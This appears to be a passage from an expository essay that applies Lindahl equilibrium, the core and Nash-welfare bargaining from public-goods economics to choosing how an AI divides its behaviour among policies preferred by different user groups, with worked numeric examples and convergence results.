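A simple procedure can find the mix without anyone solving equations. It starts from any mix that uses every policy at least a little. Each participant divides their influence among the policies in proportion to the utility each policy currently gives them. These contributions add up to a new mix, and the participants repeat the process.

Suppose the AI starts by using policies A, B and C in a third of cases each. Group 1 gets 0.333 from A and 0.183 from C, so it divides its influence of 0.6 in that proportion, putting 0.387 into A and 0.213 into C. Group 2 gets 0.333 from B and 0.183 from C, so it divides its influence of 0.4 into 0.258 for B and 0.142 for C. The new mix is therefore 0.387 of A, 0.258 of B and 0.355 of C.

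| Rounds | A | B | C | Utility of group 1 | Utility of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.258 | 0.355 | 0.582 | 0.453 |
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.228 | 0.373 | 0.604 | 0.433 |
| 10 | 0.321 | 0.132 | 0.547 | 0.622 | 0.433 |
| 20 | 0.221 | 0.050 | 0.729 | 0.622 | 0.451 |
| 50 | 0.120 | 0.000 | 0.880 | 0.604 | 0.484 |
| Limit | 0.111 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.600 | 0.489 |

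Each round multiplies every policy's fraction by the sum of its current prices. These sums start at 1.161 for A, 0.774 for B and 1.065 for C, so A grows by 16%, B shrinks by 23% and C grows by 6%. A policy grows when people would together pay more than it costs and shrinks when they would pay less. At the equilibrium, the sums for A and C are exactly 1, so the fractions stop changing.

C, the compromise that both groups support, takes over slowly. A grows for the first two rounds, because group 1 has more influence, before C begins to displace it. After ten rounds the AI would still use B in 13% of cases. A developer who stopped there would give group 2 less than its due, so it is worth checking the prices before stopping. The prices for C sum to 1.039 after ten rounds and 1.001 after fifty.

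In each round of the procedure, participants need to know only the current mix and their own values. They never see a price or anyone else's preferences. However, a policy with a fraction of zero stays at zero, so if the developer leaves a policy out at the start, the procedure will never add it, even if people want it.

The information theorist Thomas Cover published this procedure in 1984 as a way to choose investments, and versions of it also turn up in medical imaging. It worked well in practice, but for almost forty years nobody could prove how fast it converged. Renbo Zhao and, independently, Kroer and Peters then found the same bound. If there are m behaviors, then after t rounds the logarithm of Nash welfare is within

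log(m) / t

of its maximum. In Kroer and Peters's version, participants start by spreading their influence evenly over the behaviors they value, which is slightly different from starting with equal thirds. For three policies and 50 rounds, the bound guarantees a gap of no more than 0.022. In the example, the actual gap by then is about 0.0001.

The bound on the gap from maximum Nash welfare doesn't depend on the number of participants, but with more participants, the gap must be smaller to guarantee that prices sum to nearly the cost. With equal shares, a small gap of ε guarantees that no behavior's prices sum to more than 1 + 8n√ε, where n is the number of participants. For 1,000 participants and three policies, the two bounds together guarantee prices within 1% of cost only after about 700 billion rounds. The true number is probably far smaller, since these are worst-case guarantees. A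 developer can add up the prices after each round and stop when they are close enough to cost. Grouping people with the same values would also help, because everyone in such a group would make the same choices.

Kroer and Peters also explain why the procedure works so well, which Zhao had called "somewhat mysterious". The procedure is a case of *mirror descent*, a standard method for finding the best value of a function. Ordinary gradient methods add or subtract at each step, which can make a fraction negative. Mirror descent with the right measure of distance multiplies instead, so positive fractions stay positive.

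Cover's procedure is mirror descent on a function of people's individual contributions, rather than of the mix. Writing b_ij for participant i's contribution to behavior j, and x_j for everyone's contributions to it, the function to maximize is

sum over participants and behaviors of b_ij × (log v_ij − log(b_ij / x_j))

The first term is larger when people contribute to behaviors they value. The second is larger when a participant provides only a small part of a behavior's total, so it favors joining others. Group 2 values B more than C, but no other group contributes to B, while group 1 contributes to C. In each step of mirror descent, the participant's old contribution cancels out, and the new contribution is proportional to v_ij × x_j. This is the utility that behavior j currently gives them, so the step is identical to the proportional response update.

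The developer could adjust the prices instead of the mix, as an auctioneer might. It would quote each participant their own prices, lowering a price if that participant wanted less of a behavior than the developer proposed and raising it if they wanted more. Kroer and Peters sketch such a procedure but leave open whether it can be shown to converge, so proportional response is the better choice for now.

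### The case for this rule from axioms

A calculation can't tell group 1 why it should accept an outcome that gives all the gains to group 2. Gul and Pesendorfer's argument from four conditions on a fair settlement, or axioms, might do so, but the earlier version covered only equal budgets. Gul and Pesendorfer (2025), in *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, remove that restriction, so the argument now applies to shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The axioms are now:

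1. The units in which people report their values make no difference.
2. When people have nothing in common, and any outcome is a chance for one of them to win a single prize, the rule gives a single answer. It wastes none of the prize and leaves everyone some chance of winning.
3. Suppose a settlement is acceptable in one problem. In a second problem, the options and fallbacks are no better for anyone, but the settlement is still available. Then it is acceptable in the second problem too.
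4. The rule accepts no outcomes beyond those that the other axioms force it to accept.

The axiom about a single prize gives the influence shares a concrete meaning. If A and B were the only policies, the two groups would have nothing in common, and the AI would follow A in 60% of cases and B in 40%. A developer who is unsure what shares to assign could therefore ask how the AI should divide its cases if no groups agreed on anything. The rule then applies those shares to problems where compromise is possible.

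The only rule that meets all four usually accepts a range of outcomes. These are the equilibria that result when participants may ask for at most one complete mix, and they always include the Nash solution. For the political posts, the rule accepts any mix that uses A in 11% to 27% of cases and C in the rest. The Nash solution uses A in 11% of cases, which is the best accepted mix for group 2 and the worst for group 1.

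At the other end of the range, the AI uses A in 27% of cases, and group 1 pays 0.45 for C while group 2 pays 0.55. Group 1 could then afford C in 133% of cases, which it would value more than the mix. The mix is an equilibrium only because Gul and Pesendorfer rule out requests for more than 100% of cases. This restriction widens the range and benefits group 1.

The range also appears with more than two participants. Gul and Pesendorfer describe three members of an organization who choose between two new offices by lottery. With equal shares, the rule allows one office any probability from 33% to 42%. The range isn't just a quirk of their definition, because for two equal parties it contains every solution in a standard survey of bargaining theory that doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. One of those solutions would give Ann the extra half of a chocolate cake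 that she missed out on.

To get a single answer, we have to tighten the axiom about comparing problems. The mix with 27% of A is the Nash solution to a different problem, in which group 1 is guaranteed a utility of at least 0.18. Gul and Pesendorfer reason that if nobody has a compelling objection to the mix in that problem, nobody has one when the fallbacks are lower. But group 2 does seem to be able to object that group 1 could claim more in that problem because it had a fallback, which it lacks in the actual problem. If we accept this objection, we should compare only problems with the same fallbacks. This restriction is close to one of Nash's original axioms, and if we also require a single answer, only the Nash solution remains.

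Group 2's reply is persuasive, but it makes the outcome, like the stability test, depend heavily on what counts as zero.

The economists Ani Guerdjikova and Klaus Nehring gave a separate axiomatic argument for the Nash rule in a 2014 working paper on weighing experts and sources. Kroer and Peters also credit them with noticing that the rule divides each participant's influence among the behaviors in proportion to the benefit the participant gets from each, a property that can be understood without a market. Group 1 gets 0.111 of its utility from A and 0.489 from C, and it contributes those amounts. Group 2 gets all its utility from C and contributes only to C. People who find personal prices artificial may find this a more natural reason to accept the result.

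The choice between a range and a single answer matters only when people have intermediate values, such as the 0.55 that both groups assign to policy C. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that their rule also accepts only the Nash solution's utilities if every participant regards each policy as either ideal or worthless. A developer could therefore avoid the dispute by asking people only which policies they approve of, but people would then have to treat a compromise such as C as either ideal or worthless.

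## Testing whether any group would do better alone

Under the Lindahl mix, group 1 gets 0.6, which is what it could get by using its influence alone, so it cannot gain by leaving. The mix is in the core only if no coalition can gain by leaving. Foley proved that this holds for every Lindahl mix, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### Why no coalition can block a Lindahl equilibrium

Suppose some coalition proposes to leave and use its own influence to buy an amount z_j of each behavior j, and all its members prefer this to the current mix. The version of the proof by Kroer and Peters shows that the coalition can't afford it:

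1. At their personal prices, the proposal would cost each member more than their influence share. Otherwise they could have bought it, and they would have chosen it over the mix.
2. The members' bills therefore add up to more than the coalition's total influence.
3. Everyone's prices for a behavior sum to at most 1, its cost. Outsiders' prices are never negative, so the members' prices alone also sum to at most 1, and the members' bills add up to no more than the proposal costs.
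4. So the proposal costs more than the coalition has.

In symbols, where B_i is a member's share and p_ij their price for behavior j:

sum over members of B_i < sum over members and behaviors of p_ij × z_j ≤ sum over behaviors of z_j

The left side is what the coalition has and the right side is what it would spend.

In the political posts example, when the coalition is everyone, one group can gain only at the other's expense. Suppose group 1 wants the AI to use policy C in 80% of cases and A in 20%, which would raise its utility from 0.6 to 0.64. At its prices of 0.55 for C and 1 for A, this mix would cost it 0.64, more than its share of 0.6. The whole mix costs 1, so group 2's bill is 0.36, less than its share of 0.4, and its utility falls from 0.489 to 0.44.

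### What the proof assumes

Step 3 would fail if prices could be negative. Suppose some people dislike policy A so much that in equilibrium they must be paid 0.2 per unit to accept it. Their price is then −0.2, and A's supporters have to pay 1.2 per unit to cover both its cost of 1 and the compensation. If the supporters leave, they no longer have to compensate anyone and can have A for 1, so they may be able to block the equilibrium. Bergstrom and Rader give an example in which no Lindahl equilibrium is in the α-core, Aumann and Scarf's version of the core. They also show that Lindahl equilibria are always in the α-core if there are suitable limits on how much a coalition can harm others.

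The proof also assumes that a coalition loses the benefit of everything outsiders were contributing. If group 2 could leave, put its 0.4 into policy B, and still benefit from group 1's contribution of 0.489 to policy C, it would get 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.489 = 0.669, far more than it gets by staying. But group 1 would have no reason to keep contributing to C. On its own, it would do best to put everything into A, which is worth nothing to group 2.

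The assumption that outsiders contribute nothing is less realistic for the health checking, because Ana would buy five hours even if Ben left. *A Network Approach to Public Goods* (Elliott and Golub, 2021) rules out such cases by assuming that a person's own extra effort always leaves that person worse off. Outsiders who look after only themselves then do nothing, so the assumption holds.

Finally, each unit has to cost the same, an assumption that *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* also lists for the core result. If the first hours of checking were cheaper than later ones, prices based on the tenth hour's cost would overcharge a small group that wanted only the first two hours, and the group might leave to buy them itself.

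### When one member gains and nobody loses

So far, a coalition can block an outcome only if all its members gain. Kroer and Peters call the set of outcomes that no coalition can block in this way the weak core. They also define a stricter version, which we will call the *strict core*, where a coalition can block an outcome if at least one member gains and none loses.

The weak and strict core differ when someone has influence they can't use. In an example from Kroer and Peters, two participants each have half the influence. The first values only project 1, which can absorb no more than 0.25, and the second values only project 2. If each puts influence only into the project they value, the first uses 0.25 and has 0.25 left over. Giving the leftover to project 2 would help the second participant without making the first worse off. The outcome where the leftover goes unused is in the weak core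 because the first participant can't gain, but it is neither in the strict core nor Pareto efficient.

To prove that an outcome is in the strict core, we need to know that nobody could get the same utility using less than their whole share. This always holds when behaviors have no upper limits and values are linear, so the Lindahl mix for the political posts passes both tests.

### What one participant is guaranteed

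A coalition can have a single member, so the theorem also protects individuals. Someone acting alone could spend their whole share on their favorite behavior. A Lindahl mix must be worth at least as much to them:

u_i(x) ≥ B_i × (participant i's highest value for any behavior)

This also follows from the prices. No participant's price for a behavior is above 1, so a share of 0.4 always buys at least 0.4 of any behavior. Fain and colleagues call this guarantee a "sharing incentive".

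The guarantee is worth almost nothing to one of 1.2 billion users with equal shares, since it ensures their favorite behavior in less than one case in a billion. It matters more for people who agree. If 1% of users have the same values, each gets at least 1% of the value of having their favorite behavior everywhere, whether or not they know the others exist.

Two other common ideas of fairness give quite different results from the core. Suppose 99 of 100 users want only policy A and the last wants only policy B. The core contains only the mix with 99% A and 1% B. Majority rule would use A every time. Maximizing the utility of whoever gets least would use each policy half the time. Fain and colleagues say of a similar example that this favors one voter at the expense of all the others.

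### The core of the political posts

When people have something in common, the core can contain many outcomes, and most of them may not be Lindahl equilibria. For the political posts, group 1 blocks any outcome worth less than 0.6 to it, group 2 blocks any outcome worth less than 0.4 to it, and the two together block any inefficient outcome.

| Mix | Utility of group 1 | Utility of group 2 | Who blocks it |
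|---|---|---|---|
| C always | 0.55 | 0.55 | Group 1 |
| C in 8/9 of cases, A in 1/9 (Lindahl) | 0.6 | 0.489 | Nobody |
| C in 80%, A in 20% | 0.64 | 0.44 | Nobody |
| C in 8/11, A in 3/11 | 0.673 | 0.4 | Nobody |
| C in 60%, A in 40% | 0.73 | 0.33 | Group 2 |
| A in 60%, B in 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | Both together |

An efficient mix never uses both A and B, because replacing equal amounts of them with C would help both groups. Group 1 blocks any mix of B and C, because it gets at most 0.55 from such a mix and could get 0.6 alone. In a mix of A and C, group 1 gets at least 0.6 when C fills no more than 8/9 of cases, and group 2 gets at least the 0.4 it could get alone when C fills at least 8/11. The core therefore consists of the mixes of A and C in which C fills between 8/11 and 8/9 of cases.

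The Lindahl mix is at the end of this range that is best for group 2. Group 1 could get 0.6 by itself but gets only 0.55 from C, so the AI has to use A in some cases. Group 1 alone pays for A, at the full price, so it gets no more than its share would buy without anyone else. If C were a better compromise, worth 0.62 to each group, the Lindahl mix would be C in every case, with a gain of 0.02 for group 1 and 0.22 for group 2.

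Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms allow the same range. Their equilibria must be in the core by step 1 of the proof. A coalition's proposal never fills more than 100% of cases, so it makes no difference whether participants may ask for more than that.

A Lindahl equilibrium can be at one end of the core or inside it. Ben's Lindahl bill of $100 is well inside the stable range of $25 to $150, and in Takahashi's diagram of a two-person economy, the core is a curve and the Lindahl equilibrium is one point along it. Group 1 could therefore argue for 80% C and 20% A, and group 2 couldn't object that this mix is unstable. Group 2 would need another reason to prefer the Lindahl mix, such as the axioms behind the Nash solution.

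### Searching for a coalition that could block

Suppose a developer has a proposed mix x and wants to know whether it is in the core. The direct method is to take each coalition in turn and look for the proposal that gives its members the largest gain t that all of them can have:

maximize t, subject to
- value of the proposal to member i ≥ u_i(x) + t, for every member
- total amount of the proposal ≤ the coalition's total influence
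- no negative amounts

With linear values, this is a *linear program*, which computers solve quickly even when it is large. If the best t is above zero, the coalition blocks. For the mix with 60% A and 40% B, the program for both groups together gives t = 0.04, with a proposal of 80% C and 20% A.

Testing whether any group would do better alone is difficult because there are so many possible coalitions. Two groups can form three coalitions, 20 can form about a million, and 300 can form about 2 × 10^90. In *Testing Core Membership in Public Goods Economies*, Bodwin (2017) points out that this difficulty makes the core less convincing as a notion of stability, since the core assumes that people can find a profitable coalition whenever one exists.

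Grouping people with identical values greatly reduces the number of coalitions the developer has to check. If some members of a group would gain from a proposal, the rest would too, and including them would give the coalition more influence. The developer therefore only has to consider coalitions that include all or none of each group.

If there are few policies, searching over alternative mixes of them may be easier than searching over coalitions. For each alternative, the developer divides each participant's current utility by the utility they would get if the AI followed the alternative in every case. A coalition with half of the influence can bring about the alternative in half of the cases, so its members gain if their ratios are below 0.5. The developer can list participants from the lowest ratio to the highest and keep a running total of their shares of influence. If the total ever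 exceeds the latest ratio, the people counted so far can block. With three policies, there are only two fractions to vary, and a fine grid of alternatives would catch all but the smallest gains, even with a million participants.

With many behaviors, neither search may be practical. The best-studied case is *committee elections*, in which voters choose a fixed number of candidates and each candidate either wins a seat or doesn't. Munagala, Shen and Wang (2022), in *Auditing for Core Stability in Participatory Budgeting*, proved that testing a committee is NP-hard even if each voter approves of at most six candidates and each candidate has at most two supporters. No method is therefore fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (2025) has a similar result for arrangements in which participants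 share data with one another. Neither result covers a behavior mix without upper limits, which could be easier to test.

Munagala and colleagues also measure how far an outcome is from the core, based on the fraction of its influence that a coalition would need to do better than it does now. With 60% C and 40% A, group 2 gets 0.33 and could match that by spending 82.5% of its influence on policy B. A lower fraction means a stronger complaint, and the calculation also identifies the coalition that has it. For committees, even estimating the lowest such fraction to within about 37% is NP-hard, but a fast method can estimate it with an error that grows only with the logarithm of the number of voters or candidates, whichever is smaller.

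### Using prices as proof

A developer doesn't need to search for a blocking coalition if the proposed mix passes the test for proportional fairness, which requires that no behavior's personal prices add up to more than 1. A mix that passes is a Lindahl equilibrium, and no coalition can block it. For the political posts, the test takes three sums, however many people are in each group.

Passing the test shows that a mix is in the core, but some mixes in the core fail it. For example, the mix of 80% C and 20% A is in the core but fails because the prices for C sum to 1.016.

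The same four steps also give a bound when the largest total is slightly above 1. If it is 1.016, at least one member of any breakaway coalition would gain no more than 1.6%. After fifty rounds of proportional response, the largest total was 1.001, so a developer could stop there and promise that no group can leave and make all its members more than 0.1% better off. That is probably stable enough, since people can report their values only roughly.

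The price test is fast because it implicitly lets people join a coalition in part. A participant who commits half of their influence to a breakaway coalition needs to get only half of their current utility from it. For a mix with linear values and no upper limits, the prices pass the test exactly when no partial coalition can block the mix. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) uses a similar idea for committees. It replaces the search over coalitions with one linear program. If no partial coalition can block, there is a list of payments that proves it. Munagala and colleagues found that the difficulty comes mainly from requiring each voter to be entirely in or out. Their problem stays hard if candidates can win fractions of a seat, but becomes easy if voters can join in part.

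### What local information can prove

Bodwin found that Lindahl equilibria are exactly the core outcomes that someone can verify from *local information*, meaning how much each participant would value small changes from the current outcome.

The result builds on work by Elliott and Golub, in which each person chooses how much effort to put into something that benefits others. They show that an outcome is a Lindahl equilibrium if each person's effort equals a weighted sum of everyone else's. The weight on another person's effort is how much the first person values a little more of it, measured in units of their own effort. Bodwin restates the condition as a test of whether anyone would gain or lose if everyone changed their effort by the same tiny percentage. The condition holds if nobody would.

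Ana and Ben meet this condition at the Lindahl prices. If both contribute 1% less, they lose a tenth of an hour of checking. Ana saves $2 and loses about $2 worth of checking, while Ben saves $1 and loses about $1 worth.

We can use this to rule out every breakaway. Suppose a coalition could do better by breaking away. Bodwin shows that, because the current outcome is efficient, no member would contribute more in the breakaway than now. If everyone's contributions shrink steadily to zero, nobody gains at any point, because the first small cut brings no gain and, with diminishing returns, further cuts are no better. But consider the first moment when some coalition member's contribution falls to what they would contribute in the breakaway. Everyone else still contributes at least as much as in the breakaway, so this member is at least as well off as in the breakaway, and therefore better off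 than now. This contradicts the fact that nobody gains, so the breakaway can't exist.

Now suppose that Ben pays only $50 and Ana pays $250, which is also in the core. If both contribute 1% less, Ana saves $2.50 and loses about $2 worth of checking, so she gains. If every hour were worth $20 to her, like the tenth, she would do better to cancel the whole arrangement. She stays only because the earlier hours are worth more to her, which we can't learn from how she values small changes. Not needing to know this is a practical advantage of Lindahl equilibria for AI, because users can probably judge a slight change to a model they know better than a world in which it gives them nothing.

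For other core outcomes, Bodwin's method avoids checking every coalition. It starts with everyone and looks for an outcome that would make all of them better off than they are now. If there is none, it identifies someone who would contribute nothing in any breakaway, removes that person and repeats. With 1,000 participants, this requires solving about 2,000 optimization problems instead of checking 2^1000 − 1 coalitions. But the method assumes that each person's contribution benefits everyone else. This is true of the health checking but not of the political posts, where group 1's spending on policy A doesn't benefit group 2.

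### Prices that change with the amount

If each person's price can vary from unit to unit, prices can support the rest of the core too. In a *cost-share equilibrium*, each person has a schedule that sets their bill for every possible amount of the public good. Nobody's bill falls as the amount rises, the bills always cover the cost, and everyone likes the same amount best, given their own schedule.

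For example, Ana could pay the full $30 an hour for the first five hours, and after that she could pay $20 an hour and Ben $10. Both would still want ten hours. Ana would pay $250 and Ben $50, the division that local information couldn't verify. If Ana instead paid in full for the first 7.5 hours, Ben's bill would be $25, the lowest in the core. If Ben paid in full for the first 2.5 hours, his bill would be $150, the highest in the core.

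Weber and Wiesmeth, in *The equivalence of core and cost share equilibria in an economy* (1992), proved that this works in general when there is one public good and people pay for it with one private good, such as money. The core and the set of cost-share equilibria are then identical, and the schedules with a constant price per unit correspond to Lindahl equilibria. The theorem doesn't cover the political posts, which involve three policies. Where it does apply, stability doesn't determine whether Ana or Ben should pay more for the early hours. Lindahl equilibrium splits the cost of those hours in the same proportion as the cost of the last one, and Ana and Ben could accept or reject that split on grounds of fairness without making the arrangement unstable.

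## Why a larger population does not narrow the stable outcomes

Ben's bill for the health checking can be anything from $25 to $150, partly because he and Ana have nobody else to deal with. With public goods, adding people doesn't generally narrow the range of stable outcomes, as adding traders does in an ordinary market, and sometimes it widens the range. So a developer with a billion users can't assume that only the Lindahl division is stable, which would let it skip most arguments about fairness.

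### How more traders narrow the core of a market

Suppose one person has a kilo of bread and another has a kilo of cheese. Each values a meal at the kilos of bread in it times the kilos of cheese, so bread alone or cheese alone is worth nothing. An efficient trade gives the bread owner the same fraction of each food and the cheese owner the rest. Any fraction from 0 to 1 gives an outcome in the core, because neither person can get anything of value alone. In the competitive outcome, where both trade at a price they take as given, each person gets half of each food.

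A second bread owner and a second cheese owner now join. If someone proposes giving each bread owner 0.3 kilos of each food and each cheese owner 0.7, the two bread owners can make a separate deal with one of the cheese owners. Together the three have two kilos of bread and one of cheese. The cheese owner takes a kilo of bread and half a kilo of cheese, which is worth 0.5 instead of 0.49. Each bread owner takes half a kilo of bread and a quarter of a kilo of cheese, which is worth 0.125 instead of 0.09. All three gain, and the other cheese owner is left with a kilo of cheese.

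Because of deals like this, a bread owner's portion has to be between 0.414 and 0.586 when there are two owners of each kind. With 100 of each, it has to be between 0.499 and 0.501.

Francis Edgeworth conjectured in 1881 that the core of a market shrinks to the competitive outcomes in this way, and Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved it in 1963. Their proof used a *replica population*, which copies each type of person the same number of times. Conley (1992), in *Convergence Theorems on the Core of a Public Goods Economy*, explains that economists value the result because outcomes outside the core are unlikely to last. If only competitive outcomes remain in the core, economists have a good reason to study them.

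The *Shapley value* is a rule for fair division that gives each person their average contribution to the groups they could join. In *Shapley Value And Lindahl Equilibrium For An Economy With A Public Good*, Gardner notes that competition, the core and the Shapley value all lead to the same allocation when there are no public goods and the population is a *continuum*, meaning it is so large that no individual makes a difference.

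*The core and the Lindahl equilibrium of an economy with a public good* (Muench, 1972) also used a continuum of people for its counterexample with public goods, and other economists soon found more such examples. Conley argues that it is hard to tell which large but finite population a continuum describes here, because each person's private consumption is infinitely small compared with the public good everyone shares. A replica population avoids this problem.

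### Identical people who share a bill

The core can fail to shrink as the population grows, even when everyone is identical. *The Edgeworth Conjecture in a Public Goods Economy* (Buchholz and Peters, 2007) shows this with simple algebra for people who value private consumption and a public good equally.

Suppose each of n people has an income of 1. Each person pays part of it as a tax toward a public good, which costs 1 per unit, and keeps the rest as private consumption x. Each person's utility is x × G, where G is the total amount of the public good.

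A person values one more unit of the public good at x/G units of private consumption. Samuelson's condition requires these values to sum to the unit's cost, which is 1, so total private consumption must equal G. Half of all income, n/2, therefore goes to the public good in an efficient outcome. Each person pays 1/2 in the Lindahl equilibrium.

Other efficient outcomes raise the same total but charge some people more than others. To see which of them are in the core, consider a coalition of k people:

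1. On its own, the coalition has an income of k. It does best to spend k/2 on the public good and keep k/2 for private consumption.
2. Its members then have only k/n as much of the public good as before. To be as well off as before, each needs n/k times as much private consumption.
3. The coalition can therefore block if n/k times its members' current private consumption comes to less than k/2.

The people with the least private consumption can meet this condition most easily. An efficient outcome is therefore in the core exactly when, for every k from 1 to n,

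sum of the k smallest private consumptions ≥ k² / 2n

In *Equity as a Prerequisite for Stability of Cooperation on Global Public Good*, Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2015) prove a similar result for people with different incomes and tastes. They measure a person's burden by how much of the public good that person would give up to avoid contributing. If any coalition can block an efficient outcome, so can a coalition of the people with the heaviest burdens.

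With k = 1, the condition requires everyone to keep at least 1/(2n) of their income. The highest possible tax is therefore 3/4 for two people and 7/8 for four. The lowest possible tax is 1/(2n), so the range widens at both ends as n grows.

| Number of people | Bread owner's portion in the core | Individual tax in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.414 to 0.586 | 0.125 to 0.875 |
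| 20 | 0.487 to 0.513 | 0.025 to 0.975 |
| 200 | 0.499 to 0.501 | 0.0025 to 0.9975 |

The competitive portion and the Lindahl tax are both 0.5 in every row. As the population grows, the bread owner's portion has to get closer to 0.5, while the tax can be almost anything.

The difference comes from what people lose by leaving. Bread owners who leave a cheese owner behind lose only the cheese they would have got from that person. Under Foley's rule, however, a departing coalition gives up all the public good that outsiders would have paid for. For example, someone in a population of 1,000 who pays a tax of 0.9995 keeps only 0.0005 but enjoys 500 units of the public good, for a utility of 0.25. Alone, they could at best keep 0.5 and buy 0.5 units, which also gives a utility of 0.25. They therefore gain nothing by leaving, even though others with the same income and tastes pay almost no tax.

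The condition for the core also protects large groups better than individuals. It implies that the most heavily taxed fraction p of the population must have at least p² of all private consumption, so the most heavily taxed half must have at least a quarter and the most heavily taxed tenth at least a hundredth. This still permits a lot of inequality. For example, four identical people could pay taxes of 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and no coalition could block.

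Treating copies alike doesn't shrink the core either. If half the people pay 3/4 and the other half pay 1/4, the outcome is in the core whether there are two people or two billion. Takahashi, following a 1976 argument by Nikaido, also uses a diagram to conclude that copying two types of people removes nothing from the core.

Concentrating income does narrow the range. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters also consider two people with the same tastes and a total income of 1. If one has income y, that person's private consumption in the core ranges from y²/2 to y − y²/2. The width of this range is y × (1 − y), which is 0.25 when incomes are equal and only 0.09 when one person has 90% of the income. So one possible reason for a narrow stable range is that one party holds most of the resources.

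### The same influence spread over more people

When people contribute influence instead of money, adding identical copies of each person leaves the core unchanged. Identical taxpayers can pay different taxes and so have different amounts left to spend. But identical people who share one mix of AI behavior all get the same value from it, and unused influence is worth nothing.

Suppose group 1's influence of 0.6 belongs to 600 million people and group 2's 0.4 belongs to 400 million, with each person holding a billionth of the total. Any coalition that can block a mix can also admit everyone else who shares a member's values, since they would gain too and would add influence. So only coalitions of whole groups matter, and the two-group version already allowed for those.

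The stable mixes for the political posts are therefore the same for a billion people as for two organizations. In each mix, the AI follows policy C (the persuasive post with the best objection included) in 73% to 89% of cases and policy A (the most persuasive post) in the rest.

Real users differ from one another, and a more varied population can widen the range of stable outcomes. Suppose half of group 1's influence belongs to moderates, who value policy C at 0.8 instead of 0.55, and nothing else changes.

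| Population | One end of the core | Other end of the core | Lindahl mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 27% A, 73% C | 11% A, 89% C | 11% A, 89% C |
| Half of group 1's influence held by moderates | 27% A, 73% C | 75% C, 25% B | 100% C |

Group 1 as a whole could block always using C, because it could get 0.6 on its own. But the moderates get 0.8 from C, so they have no reason to help block it, and the rest of group 1 has too little influence to do so alone. The moderates would want to leave only if the AI used policy B, the neutral list of arguments, in more than a quarter of cases, because they would then get less than 0.6.

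Different newcomers could narrow the range instead. Their effect depends on what they value and how much influence they hold, and a developer can't infer either from a large number of users.

### When the core does shrink

Conley found that either of two conditions on people's preferences is enough to make the core of a public goods economy converge to the Lindahl equilibria. Convergence here means that, for any fixed amount, however small, the fraction of people whose contributions differ from their Lindahl contributions by at least that amount goes to zero as the population grows.

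One condition is *asymptotic satiation*. Suppose a person has a fixed fraction of a public good, such as half or a hundredth. Under asymptotic satiation, the amount of money they would give up to have all of it falls to zero as the total grows. Conley's example is cable television. Someone with ten channels might pay a lot for ten more, but someone with a thousand would hardly notice another thousand. The identical taxpayers don't meet the condition, because going from half of the public good to all of it is worth half of their private consumption to them, however large the total is.

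To see why the condition works, suppose that nobody has more than $1,000 and the public good keeps growing with the population. Conley shows that Lindahl contributions then fall toward zero. Now suppose an outcome charges a tenth of the population at least $10 too much.

1. The overcharged people leave, and each pays $5 toward a public good of their own.
2. That comes to $0.50 per head of the whole population. The whole population can't have been paying more than $1,000 per head, so the departing group can afford at least 1/2,000 of the original public good.
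3. In a large enough population, the difference between 1/2,000 of the public good and all of it is worth less than $5 to each of them.
4. Each of them saves at least $5 and loses less than $5, so they block the outcome.

The health checking meets the condition in the simplest way, because neither Ana nor Ben gains anything from more than 20 hours of it. Suppose there are many copies of Ana and Ben, everyone benefits from the same checking, and it still costs $30 an hour. To keep the numbers simple, let all the Anas pay the same amount and all the Bens pay the same amount.

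| Copies of each | Hours bought | Total bill | Each Ben's Lindahl bill | Each Ben's bill in the core | The Bens' part of the total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $300 | $100 | $25 to $150 | 8% to 50% |
| 10 | 19 | $570 | $19 | $0.25 to $55 | 0.4% to 96% |
| 100 | 19.9 | $597 | $1.99 | $0.0025 to $5.95 | 0.04% to 99.7% |

In dollars, the core converges as Conley's theorem predicts. The width of the range for Ben's bill has fallen from $125 to about $6, and with a billion people it would be a tiny fraction of a cent.

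The range of stable ways to divide the bill between the two types, though, widens as the population grows. With 100 copies of each type, the Bens as a group could pay almost nothing or almost everything. The 100 Anas would buy nearly 20 hours even if they had to pay for all of them, so they have no reason to leave an outcome in which they pay nearly the whole bill. The same is true of the 100 Bens. Conley's result therefore guarantees that hardly anyone pays much more than their Lindahl bill, but it doesn't determine which type should pay. That may not matter when the cost is a fraction of a cent each, but it would if the same reasoning were used to decide how much each group owes for an expensive program.

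Conley's other condition, *strict nonsatiation*, is close to the opposite. It assumes that one more unit of a public good is worth at least some fixed amount of private consumption to each person, however much of the good there already is. In a large population, the total value of one more unit then always exceeds its cost, so almost everyone contributes almost everything they own. The core converges because hardly any private consumption is left to divide unequally. Conley remarks that such tastes might describe members of utopian communities but clearly not most people.

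The theorem also holds when some types meet one condition and the rest meet the other. In most populations, however, some types meet neither. Conley reports finding in a companion paper that the two conditions are almost necessary as well as sufficient, and that the core "generically" does not converge. Roughly, this means convergence is a special case. Allouch (2010), in *A core-equilibrium convergence in a public goods economy*, likewise calls convergence "the exception rather than the rule".

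### Rules that give small coalitions more power

Changing what coalitions are able to do can also shrink the core. Valery Vasil'ev, Shlomo Weber and Hans Wiesmeth did this in 1995, and *Edgeworth and Lindahl-Foley equilibria of a general equilibrium model with private provision* (Florenzano and del Mercato, 2006) develops the idea further. Their rule divides the public good by the number of people of one's own type who share it. That number is the total number of copies of the type in the whole population but only the number of members of that type in a coalition, so a small coalition needs much less of the public good to make its members equally well off.

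Under this rule, the identical taxpayers have only one stable outcome. A person who stays and keeps a share x of their income has a utility of x times the public good per head, which is x × 1/2. A person who leaves can keep 0.5 and buy 0.5 units without sharing them, for a utility of 0.25. Anyone who keeps less than half of their income will therefore leave. Since the average person keeps exactly half, nobody can keep more than half unless someone else keeps less, so everyone must pay the Lindahl tax of 1/2, however large the population is.

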